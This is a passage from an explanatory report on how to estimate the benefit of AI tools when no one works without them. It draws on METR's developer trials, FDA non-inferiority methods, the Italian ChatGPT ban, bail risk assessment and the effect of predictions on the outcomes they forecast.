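Even if everyone had cooperated fully, the trial would have compared developers who were used to AI with the same developers working on a task without it. If they had become slower at working alone, this would have exaggerated the benefit of AI, whereas the missing people and tasks would have made it look smaller. METR didn't measure how much slower developers had become at working alone, so its estimate is a lower limit only if that effect was small.

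### How much the missing tasks could matter

A made-up case gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that without AI, developers would spend 60% of their time on tasks they submit to a trial and 40% on tasks they hold back. AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks, as METR measured for its new developers, and 50% on the others. The overall saving is then

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 50% = 22.4%

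The trial would report 4% when the true figure was about 22%. If developers held back only a tenth of their work, the true figure would be 8.6%. We can't tell which case is closer to reality from METR's 30% to 50%, because that is a share of developers, not of tasks or hours. METR believes only a minority of tasks were missing.

The 40% also has to be a share of the time the tasks would take without AI. If it is a share of the time developers spend when they use AI, the overall saving is about 30%. In 100 hours of work with AI, they would spend 60 on tasks that would otherwise take 62.5 and 40 on tasks that would otherwise take 80, so AI would save 42.5 hours out of 142.5.

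The calculation also assumes that developers would have done the missing tasks anyway, but often they wouldn't have. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain in the value of their work, and the gain on the tasks they do now. Suppose a developer used to finish ten features a week, at four hours each. AI doesn't speed these up, but it cuts the time to build a data dashboard from twenty hours to one. She now finishes nine features and four dashboards a week, and each dashboard is worth half a feature.

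She has gained nothing on her old tasks. Her new week's work would have taken 116 hours without AI, so she is 2.9 times as fast on her new tasks. The value of her work has risen by 10%, from ten features to the equivalent of eleven. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks like these dashboards "Cadillac tasks". In a further note on this substitution, METR (2026) examines an estimate in which AI cuts the time a task takes by 80%. This saving has a weight of only 0.11 in the estimate, so total output rises by about 17% (0.11 × ln 5), and METR thinks even this is probably too high.

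If a developer holds back a dashboard that would take twenty hours to build without AI, the comparison may therefore miss a large saving of time but only a small gain in value. The gain in value matters more to a hospital or company deciding whether AI is worth having.

### What can replace the unassisted group

METR lists six ways forward, three of which still need people to work without AI. METR could run shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refused. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but might make the work less realistic. Or it could randomise developers instead of tasks. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but each would risk having to work without AI on every task, so more might refuse to take part. The trial would also need more developers for the same precision.

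The other three methods don't need a group that works without AI. METR could study records of how people use AI, ask people how much it helps them, or test what AI agents can do alone. These methods are cheaper and don't require anyone to give up AI, but someone has to estimate what people would have done without it.

In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), another AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using a coding agent in January 2026 and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because staff used the agent where they expected it to help and sometimes did work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, work that would otherwise have been skipped made up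 about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pieces of work. The model's estimates were also mostly higher than the staff members' own estimates.

The transcripts also suggest that METR's trials may have missed some of the benefit. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, whereas people in the trials did one task at a time. But this is a correlation among seven colleagues, and the extra tasks may have been worth less.

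Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and the median reported gain in speed was 3 times. The respondents thought that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial involved different people and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the trial's developers had also believed that AI was helping them.

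METR also doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Taken at face value, this means that if a trial offered to pay people that much to work without AI for a month, about half would still refuse. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and an AI model estimated the salaries. It suggests that future surveys take AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. This would make people think harder about their answers and also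 create a small comparison group working without AI.

Others have tried to estimate AI's effect from the amount of code produced. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents at least double what a researcher there achieves, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. A Harvard study of more than 700 software companies gives some reason to doubt that condition. It found that the amount of code rose by 30% after the companies introduced agents, but the rate at which they completed tasks and major features did not change significantly (UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*).

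By March 2026, 95% of the companies in that study had introduced coding agents. An evaluator would find few companies that never had them, and those few are probably unusual in other ways. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, includes no developer trial since the follow-up.

### Hidden AI use in control groups

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. Researchers noticed this early among crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and supply much of the data on human judgement. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 of them to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers used keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and language models have improved greatly since. In a later survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants on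 an online research platform admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

If AI helps, hidden use in the control group makes it look less helpful. Suppose AI raises scores by 12 points and a share h of the control group secretly gets the full benefit. The trial would measure a gain of 12 × (1 − h) points, or between 6.5 and 8 points at the rates Veselovsky and colleagues estimated. A researcher who knew h could divide by 1 − h to recover the 12. But the people who cheat may be those AI helps most, and then the corrected figure would be wrong for everyone else. Hidden use also conceals harm, because the AI's mistakes are harder to see when the control group makes them too.

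Asking people not to use AI helps only partly. In a second study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues found that use fell by about half when they asked workers not to use language models and made using them harder, for example by blocking copy and paste. Recording screens, as METR did in its first trial, is more reliable but costs more and may deter participants. Supervised tests are more reliable still, though they suit a one-hour exercise better than a month of ordinary work.

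People in the control group may also read an AI's answers to the test questions without breaking any rules. Many trials let them search the web, since that is how people worked before chatbots, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. The Pew Research Center found that about 18% of Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025 produced such an answer.

The researcher has to decide what "without AI" should mean. Banning the web keeps AI out, but it also takes away the ordinary search that people had long before AI, so the AI looks better than it would against people who could search. Removing the AI answers from the results page comes closest to the old way of working, although some of the linked pages will still be written by AI. Leaving search as it is makes sense for a company that wants to know what a chatbot would add to the tools its staff already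 have, but the company won't learn how they would have worked if there had been no AI.

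## Estimating the missing baseline from earlier data and interruptions

When everyone works with the AI, an evaluator has to use other evidence to estimate how people would do without it. Drug researchers have long had a similar problem. Once doctors have a drug that saves lives, researchers can't ethically give half the patients in the next trial a placebo. They give those patients the existing drug, and use old trials to estimate how the new drug would have done against a placebo.

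The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on this. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the FDA's edition of a guideline that it shares with European and Japanese regulators. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) adds the statistical methods.

### How drug trials manage without a placebo group

Let C be the average result with the current drug, T the result with the new one and P the result with a placebo, with higher numbers being better. Then

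T − P = (C − P) − (C − T)

The new trial measures C − T, and C − P comes from old trials. Before the trial, the researchers set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will allow. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below the margin.

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect the current drug should have compared with a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the current one by less than M1 must have some effect, but perhaps only a tiny one. Researchers therefore usually set a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept.

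The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Placebo trials of an older drug, streptokinase, had shown that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 at the lower end of the confidence interval. The FDA took 2.1 as M1 and allowed reteplase to lose half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

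A new drug can pass as "non-inferior" even when the trial has shown it to be worse than the old one. This happens when the whole confidence interval for C − T lies between zero and the margin.

The method also assumes that the current drug still has the effect it had in the old trials, which is called the *constancy assumption*. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in patients who were taking diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still add as much benefit.

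The trial also needs *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike and the new one may pass. Careless work that would tend to make an ordinary trial fail can therefore make a non-inferiority trial succeed.

### Replacing the placebo with unaided doctors

Suppose version 1 of a clinic's AI beat unaided doctors in a randomised trial. By the time the supplier offers version 2, every doctor uses version 1. The clinic can compare the two versions and use the old trial to infer how version 2 would do against unaided doctors. The unaided doctors take the place of the placebo group in this comparison.

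For the clinic, M1 is the lower end of version 1's advantage over unaided doctors, and M2 is the largest loss the clinic would accept. The FDA lets researchers choose a larger M2 if a drug has another important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The clinic might do the same for a version that raises fewer false alarms.

Assay sensitivity also matters in trials of AI, which can easily lack it. If doctors have stopped looking at the AI's marks, they will find the same tumours with either version, and even a useless version 2 will pass. A clinic could check for this by adding a deliberately weakened version to a test on old films with known diagnoses. If the doctors do equally well with the weakened version, the test can't show that version 2 is any good.

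The constancy assumption is harder to carry over. Some of the difficulties are the same as in medicine. For example, better scanners might help unaided doctors more than they help the software. The FDA notes that relative effects often change less than absolute ones when background rates change. If unaided doctors find 80 of every 100 tumours and doctors with version 1 find 84, the absolute effect is four more tumours found and the relative effect is a fifth fewer misses. If clearer films then reduce the unaided misses from 20 to 10, the same relative effect means finding only two more tumours.

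The analogy fails because AI changes the doctors. If researchers could run a placebo group today, they could measure the current drug's effect directly, because patients who have never taken a drug are much the same whether or not it is on sale. A clinic that had a group of its doctors work without AI today would get the withdrawal baseline, because those doctors have already used the AI.

Doctors' results with version 1 can also change, even though the software stays the same. In the invented X-ray clinic, doctors using version 1 found 84 tumours in the first month and 79 three years later. If version 2 now also yields 79, it is one tumour behind the 80 that never-exposed doctors would find, although the old trial would imply that it is four ahead of unaided doctors.

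### How small losses add up

Even if constancy holds, an AI can get worse over a series of updates that each pass their trial. Suppose version 1 beat unaided humans by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7. Later trials show that version 2 is no more than 2 points worse than version 1, and version 3 no more than 2 points worse than version 2.

| Version | Smallest lead over humans if version 1's lead is 4 | Smallest lead if version 1's lead is 1 |
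|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |

Version 3 may therefore be no better than the humans, or 3 points worse at the low end, although every version passed.

This is the worst case, and the trials' own estimates may be more accurate. Suppose each later trial estimated a loss of 0.5 points, with an interval from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2. The best estimate of version 3's lead is then 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 points. The errors in three separate trials are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the half-widths of their intervals combine as √(3² + 1.5² + 1.5²), or about 3.7. The interval for version 3's lead is therefore −0.7 to 6.7 points.

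The FDA calls this the synthesis method. Adding the half-widths instead gives 6, which puts the lower end at −3 again. The FDA generally prefers this more cautious calculation for showing that a drug has any effect at all, partly because it leaves some room for the constancy assumption to be wrong. By either method, the trials have not shown that version 3 beats unaided humans.

The FDA's approach would have exposed the problem at version 2, because M1 is only 1 point here and a margin of 2 is too wide. When the evidence comes from a single old trial, the FDA suggests that researchers might use a 99% interval instead. That interval runs from about 0.06 to 7.94, so the margin could be at most about 0.06 points. If two versions were equally good, ruling out a loss of 0.06 points would take over a thousand times as many cases as ruling out a loss of 2.

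Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, comparing possible rules for approving updates. The FDA had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance. Under most of the rules they compared, a new version had to be better on either sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and no more than five points worse on the other.

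In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one version to the next. The table shows averages over 50 runs of 200 steps each.

| Rule | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
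| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.1% |

When updates were compared only with the latest version, about nine passed, and together they lowered each measure by about seven points. A manufacturer might cause this unintentionally by trying to make the software cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data.

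Comparing only with the first version has a different weakness, because a bad update can still beat the original. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The final sensitivity was 74.9% under this rule, compared with 80.1% under the rule that used the latest version. Similarly, an AI that only ever had to beat unaided humans could lose most of what it had gained and still pass.

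Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each new version with all the approved ones. This delays good updates. When every proposed version was four points better than the current one, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with this rule and 77.1% when each new version was compared with only the latest one.

The protection also depends on stable conditions. When the ranking of the versions changed over time, the stricter rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also states that such guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout.

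A clinic can save version 1 of its AI software and run it on this year's films, but it can't do the same with its doctors as they were before the AI. A frozen model of their earlier decisions might partly replace them. If the AI only advises, the clinic can't fully recreate version 1's results either, because the doctors using it will have changed.

### Late adopters as a control group

Hospitals rarely all adopt an AI at the same time, so those still without it can provide a never-exposed baseline for those that have it. This resembles the stepped double wedge, except that the hospitals choose their own adoption dates.

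Three hypothetical hospitals each find 80 of every 100 tumours without AI. After adopting it, each finds 84 in the first year, 82 in the second, 80 in the third and 78 in the fourth. Bold figures are results with AI.

| Year | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | **84** | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | **82** | **84** | 80 |
| 4 | **80** | **82** | **84** |
| 5 | **78** | **80** | **82** |

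In year 2, a comparison with East and South shows that the AI helps North find four more tumours. In year 3, a comparison with South shows that this gain has shrunk to two. South then adopts the AI too. By year 5, North finds two fewer tumours than it would have found without the AI. An evaluator can see that North's results have fallen, but cannot tell whether the AI or a change in patients is responsible, because no hospital remains that has never used the AI.

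Using North as South's control in year 4 overstates the benefit to South. North's use of the AI didn't change that year, but its result was still falling because of the AI. South's result rose by four and North's fell by two, so the comparison counts North's fall as a benefit to South and gives six instead of the real four. Some common regression methods include such comparisons automatically, so the evaluator has to check which hospitals serve as controls.

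The later years are still useful for measuring habituation. In year 4, North is in its third year with the AI and South is in its first. If the hospitals are otherwise alike, the difference of four tumours is how much assisted results decline between the first and third years of use.

The comparison with late adopters works only if results at the early and late hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the AI, though they can start at different levels. If North adopted early because it was keen on improvement and was already gaining a point a year, the comparison would count that point as an effect of the AI. Results from the years before adoption can reveal such a difference, but they can't prove that it would have stayed the same.

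The late adopters must also be unaffected by AI until they adopt it. South might stop training its staff to read films alone as soon as it signs the contract, or its doctors might already use a chatbot privately. The hospitals that have not yet adopted AI also become less typical as their number falls.

An evaluator who knows that South will adopt the AI next year should therefore test its doctors now. The results can't provide a control group for later years, but they will be a recent record of how the doctors performed before any exposure to the AI.

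### Old records and trends

A clinic without a control hospital can compare its current results with its own records from before it introduced the AI. This comparison assumes that doctors who had never used the AI would do as well with today's patients as the clinic's doctors did with earlier ones. The Polish colonoscopy study relied on this assumption when it used detection rates from before the AI as its baseline.

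Drug regulators distrust such historical controls. The FDA warned in its 2001 guidance that patients, diagnostic criteria and other treatments may have changed, sometimes in ways nobody recorded. Untreated patients from old records also tend to do worse than the control groups of randomised trials, possibly because researchers select healthier people for trials. Comparing patients on a new drug with those in old records can therefore make the drug look better than it is.

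The guidance therefore limits historical controls to dramatic effects on diseases with a highly predictable course. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, researchers may be able to set a margin from historical rates if 10% to 20% of patients recover untreated and 70% to 80% recover with a drug. If the rates are 40% and 55%, they can't reasonably use the 15-point gap, because a different definition of the disease or better general care could have caused it. The Polish comparisons with the earlier rate found differences of three and six points.

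The 2001 guidance recommends choosing the historical group before comparing results. It also suggests using several such groups and requiring the new treatment to beat the best of them, and having independent reviewers reassess old and new cases without knowing which are which. A clinic that has stored its X-rays could have them reassessed this way. This would correct for changes in how strictly people judge the X-rays, but not for changes in the patients.

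Unaided performance may also have been improving before the AI arrived, which would make the old average too low a baseline. Suppose doctors at another clinic found 74, 76, 78 and 80 of every 100 tumours in the four years before the AI arrived, and 83 with its help three years later.

| Assumption about unaided results | Unaided result after three years | Estimated effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
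| No further improvement | 80 | +3 |
| Each year's gain is half the last | 81.75 | +1.25 |
| Two more tumours every year | 86 | −3 |

The four earlier results fit a straight line perfectly, but they can't show how long that trend would have continued. It would have to end within ten years, when the line reaches 100 tumours out of 100. Even if the straight line is right, chance variation in the records makes the forecast uncertain. With a standard error of one tumour in each yearly figure, the forecast for the third year has a 95% range of about 82 to 90, which is consistent with either a small benefit or a substantial harm.

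Extrapolation is therefore most useful soon after adoption, when different assumptions still give similar answers but the AI has had the least time to change the doctors.

### Bans and outages

Sometimes an AI becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to the people who use it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the ban to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

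They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after it. Their main measure was whether a person produced any output on a given day. The basic calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

This removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky also allowed for fixed differences between users and for separate trends in Italy and the other countries. The intervals in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

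| Users | Active on an average day | Change caused by the ban, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 | −0.9 to +2.1 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | −0.2 to +4.0 |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | −2.9 to +1.3 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two other measures give somewhat stronger evidence that less experienced users did better. Their output rose by 2.2 points on a slightly different measure, and project owners accepted more of the code they suggested. Both results remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Experienced users may have resolved fewer reported problems, though the evidence for this is weak.

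One possible explanation is that ChatGPT gave beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky also couldn't rule out that it distracted the beginners. They classed anyone whose GitHub account dated from 2017 or later as less experienced, so that group may include some veteran programmers with new accounts.

To check that something else hadn't caused the pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis for an imaginary ban a week earlier and for the week before Easter in 2022. Neither produced a similar pattern. But their preferred measure of output had changed. It was software releases in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the study, which also used only Austria and France for comparison.

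The ban probably affected only some of the users. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists among the study's limitations that some developers may not have used ChatGPT before the ban and others may have got round it with a virtual private network (VPN). Searches for VPNs rose in Italy after the ban, and other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, remained available. Nobody knows what share of the less experienced users actually stopped using ChatGPT. If it was a fifth, and the ban affected nobody else, the 1.9 points would mean a change of nearly ten points for those who stopped.

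Even a ban that everyone obeyed would not have revealed the never-exposed baseline. Suppose all the programmers in all four countries had used ChatGPT. The Italians would have gone from assisted work, A, to the withdrawal baseline, W, while the others stayed at A. Difference-in-differences would then give

(W − A) − (A − A) = W − A

The never-exposed baseline, N, does not appear. Adding more countries wouldn't help, unless their programmers had never used ChatGPT.

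In April 2023, W and N may have been close, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. The same ban today would affect people who have used AI for years, and their unaided work might be much further from what it would have been without AI. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a ban now, even ignoring improvements in the tools.

*Beyond Code* (2025) also examines what happened when Italy lifted the ban, using programmers in France and Portugal for comparison. This helps because an effect of losing ChatGPT should reverse when people get it back, but the study still compares A with W. It also measures whether programmers took up new languages, which is closer to a measure of learning than the amount of code they produce, but it doesn't test what they can do unaided.

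Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often, so a hospital could record every hour in which its AI was down and compare doctors' readings from those hours with their readings from similar hours when it was working. It would have to check whether doctors read different films during outages. A doctor who expects the AI back by noon may leave the difficult films until then, which would make unaided work look better than it is. If the system fails when it is overloaded, outages will also happen at busy times, when doctors make more mistakes anyway.

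When an outage affects every user at once, there is no control group. The FDA's 2001 guidance discusses trials that give a drug, replace it with a placebo and then give the drug again. Without a separate control group, researchers have to assume what would have happened if they had changed nothing. That assumption is reasonable for general anaesthesia, where the effect is immediate and obvious, but much less so for a drop of a few points in tumour detection.

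Outages also supply few cases. In the invented X-ray clinic, doctors find 79% of tumours with the AI on and 72% with it off. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the clinic would need about 300 films with tumours from its outages, even if it knew the assisted rate exactly. A single clinic could take many years to collect that many, and its doctors would keep changing in the meantime.

Withdrawing the AI permanently provides more data and shows how unaided work recovers. If the clinic's doctors improved from 72 to 80 over a year without the AI and then stayed there, the evaluator might take 80 as the never-exposed baseline. That could be too low if the doctors never regain some of their skill, or too high if the year of attention to their performance made them better than they would otherwise have been.

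An evaluator can learn more by combining an interruption with the original trial. If the clinic kept the trial's films, its current doctors could read them again without the AI. Using the same films rules out a change in patients, so a fall from 80 to 72 would mean that the current doctors read them less well than the trial's doctors did. It wouldn't prove that the AI caused the fall, since staff may have left or become more tired. If doctors never exposed to the AI would have improved to 83 by now, the loss of skill would be 11 points, but the comparison with the trial would show only eight.

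## Correcting for institutions and records that have adapted to AI

Suppose an evaluator finds a dozen doctors who know current medicine and have never used the AI. She has them read films in today's clinic and counts the tumours they find. Deskilling can't distort her result, but that result still doesn't show how the clinic would perform if AI had never arrived, because managers have changed staffing and workload to suit the AI.

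### Unaided doctors in a changed clinic

Before a hypothetical clinic adopted AI, two doctors read every film, and each doctor read 40 films a day. Now one doctor reads each film with the AI and reads 60 a day.

| Arrangement | Tumours found per 100 |
|---|---|
| One reader with the AI, 60 films a day | 83 |
| One never-exposed reader, 60 films a day | 76 |
| One never-exposed reader, 40 films a day | 80 |
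| Two never-exposed readers, 40 films a day each | 85 |

The clinic as it used to work would find 85 tumours, two more than it finds now with AI. That 85 is a system-level baseline, the result the whole institution would get without AI. The evaluator's test leaves it out and compares only the top two rows, so the AI seems to find seven more tumours. To estimate the baseline, she needs dated records of staffing, workloads and second readings. She can then test her unaided readers at both speeds, which would show that the clinic finds four fewer tumours because of the heavier workload and five fewer because it no longer has a second reader.

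The old arrangement also took three times as much of the doctors' time per film. If they now spend the saved hours treating patients, the benefit may outweigh the loss of two tumours in every hundred. If the clinic would have dropped the second reader anyway because it couldn't hire enough doctors, 85 is too high a baseline. The evaluator therefore has to estimate what the managers would have done without AI, which she can't learn by testing doctors.

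Other changes happen outside the clinic. Medical schools may spend fewer hours on unaided reading, and insurers may pay for only one reader. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI can take these changes as given, since its choice won't reverse them, but a health ministry that wants to know whether AI has been good for patients can't take them as given, because AI may have caused them.

### Why whole hospitals must sometimes be randomised

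Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's result. This happens, for example, when doctors learn from their colleagues or when people compete for something scarce.

Suppose a hospital gives half its wards an AI that warns when a patient is getting worse. Ten patients deteriorate on the wards with the AI and ten on the others, and intensive care has ten free beds. A patient who gets a bed has a 90% chance of surviving, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance. Without the AI, each half of the hospital would get five beds, and an average of 7.5 of its ten patients would survive. In the trial, doctors on the AI wards request beds first and get eight. On average, 8.4 of their ten patients survive, compared with 6.6 of the ten on the other wards.

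The trial reports 1.8 extra survivors for every ten patients. If the hospital then installs the AI on every ward, each half gets five beds again and no extra patients survive.

Randomising whole hospitals avoids this error if each has its own beds. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving a prediction model to randomly chosen care-givers. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) suggests randomising units, teams or hospitals. For the warning system above, care-givers, teams and wards are too small to randomise separately, because they compete for the same beds. Even hospitals are too small if they regularly send each other patients. Courts that share a jail have the same problem, because when one court detains fewer people, the others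 have room to detain more.

This makes trials much less precise. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. With m patients in each hospital, and a share ρ of the variation in results lying between hospitals, n patients are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 hospitals, 1,000 patients in each and ρ = 0.01, the trial's 20,000 patients are worth about 1,820. Recruiting more patients at the same hospitals could never raise this above 2,000, so the researchers would need more hospitals.

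The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials that randomised groups or staggered the introduction of a model between them. Even in those trials, hospitals may have improved because of other efforts at the same time. Many studies instead compare results before and after a model's introduction, and some ignore the similarity between patients of the same clinician. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the patients and treatments may have changed.

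### Kentucky's return to old habits

If a government changes the rules everywhere at once, no unaffected court or hospital remains for comparison. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) analysed more than a million of the state's criminal cases and found that judges significantly changed how they set bail, but released only slightly more people before trial. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

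Judges had largely stopped acting on the tool in later years, so an evaluator who looked only at those years might call it useless, while one who looked only at the first months would expect too much of it. To tell whether a tool is bad or just ignored, an evaluator needs to know how often people follow it, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring this for hospital models. The rate can be fairly low even during a trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in Dane County, the judge went against the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases.

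Judges in Kentucky could already see risk scores before 2011, so those years aren't a clean baseline either. The law changed what judges had to do with the scores, so comparing results before and after it measures the effect of the new rule, not of risk assessment itself.

Judges can return to their old release rate while releasing different people, and bail records make that hard to assess. The Kentucky evidence therefore doesn't show that the old human baseline survives and comes back on its own.

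### Decisions that determine which outcomes are recorded

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called the missing outcomes of detained people a problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that, in general, evaluators have to use data from the decision system they hope to improve.

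Without a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, evaluators can sometimes use differences in leniency between judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used these differences to compare judges with algorithms at the same release rate.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people, and the police rearrest 18 of them. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, and the police rearrest 14. An evaluator has an algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If six of those ten were rearrested, detaining all ten would leave 80 releases and 12 rearrests. The algorithm would then have done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the evaluator would have used only recorded outcomes.

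The method can't test an algorithm that would release people whom every judge detains. It also needs judges who differ in leniency. If they all start following the same recommendations, their release rates will move closer together, and the evaluator will have less variation to use. The stricter judge's decisions will also no longer be made without AI.

Evaluators may only be able to estimate a range for the accuracy of an algorithm that would decide alone. If it would release ten people on whom the judge set cash bail, anywhere from none to all ten might have offended if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such ranges from the Dane County trial, in which an algorithm never made the decision. The ranges still showed that a large language model, like the risk score, would have classified people less accurately than the judge.

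*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains when evaluators can get a single estimate instead of a range. They must be able to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's choice of whom to release was unrelated to who would offend. The judge must also release at least some people with each combination of those characteristics. One of the main reasons for having a judge is that she may notice something relevant in court that the file leaves out, and if she does, the first assumption fails.

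An AI that influences decisions also influences which outcomes people record. Suppose 20 patients have tumours and the AI marks 15 of them. The doctor orders a scan for those 15 and for one more whose tumour she spots herself. The clinic then records only 16 tumours, so the AI's detection rate appears to be 94% (15 of 16) when it is actually 75% (15 of 20).

Suppose an unaided doctor would have found 16 of the 20 tumours, 12 that the AI marked and four that it missed. If one of those four is the extra tumour on record, she gets credit for 13 of 16, or 81%. The AI then appears to beat her by 13 percentage points, although she actually beats it by five. Most of the tumours missing from the record will come to light as the patients fall ill, so a clinic can repair its record by waiting a few years, but a court can't repair its record that way for people it detained.

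### Accurate forecasts that look wrong

Even if the record includes all the outcomes, the forecast may have changed them. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this *performative prediction*. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

Suppose a hospital's risk score correctly gives patients in one group a 30% chance of serious infection without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 20%, and only 10% of the group then fall ill. An auditor who compares the forecast with the record will conclude that the score exaggerates the risk threefold.

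If the hospital retrains the score on these records, the same kind of patient gets a score of 10%. Doctors stop the treatment, and 30 in 100 fall ill. The next retraining raises the score to 30%, and doctors resume the treatment. Over many rounds, an average of 20 in 100 fall ill, twice as many as if the hospital had kept the score that looked wrong.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to judging the danger of flu in a vaccinated population and deciding that nobody needs the vaccine. In their notation, the original score ρ₀ estimates

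E[Y | X]

which is the risk of outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. The retrained score estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

which is the risk once the hospital has calculated the original score and shown it to doctors. If every patient gets a score, the first quantity becomes a counterfactual that nobody can observe. In the terms used for doctors, the score's own records no longer contain a never-exposed baseline.

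Liley and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining makes the scores settle on one value. Let h(z) be the share of patients who fall ill if doctors see a score of z. Retraining replaces z with h(z). Because a higher score leads to more treatment, h falls as z rises, and exactly one score is still accurate after doctors act on it, the one where h(z) = z. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or steeper, retraining won't reach it unless it starts there, and the scores will end up alternating between two values.

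Suppose doctors respond more gradually, with h(z) = 30% − 0.5z. Successive scores are then 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and they approach 20%. A score of 20% is accurate, because 20% of patients fall ill when doctors see it. But when doctors saw the original score of 30%, only 15% fell ill. The more accurate score is worse for patients, although it leads to less treatment, which may matter if treatment is costly or has side effects.

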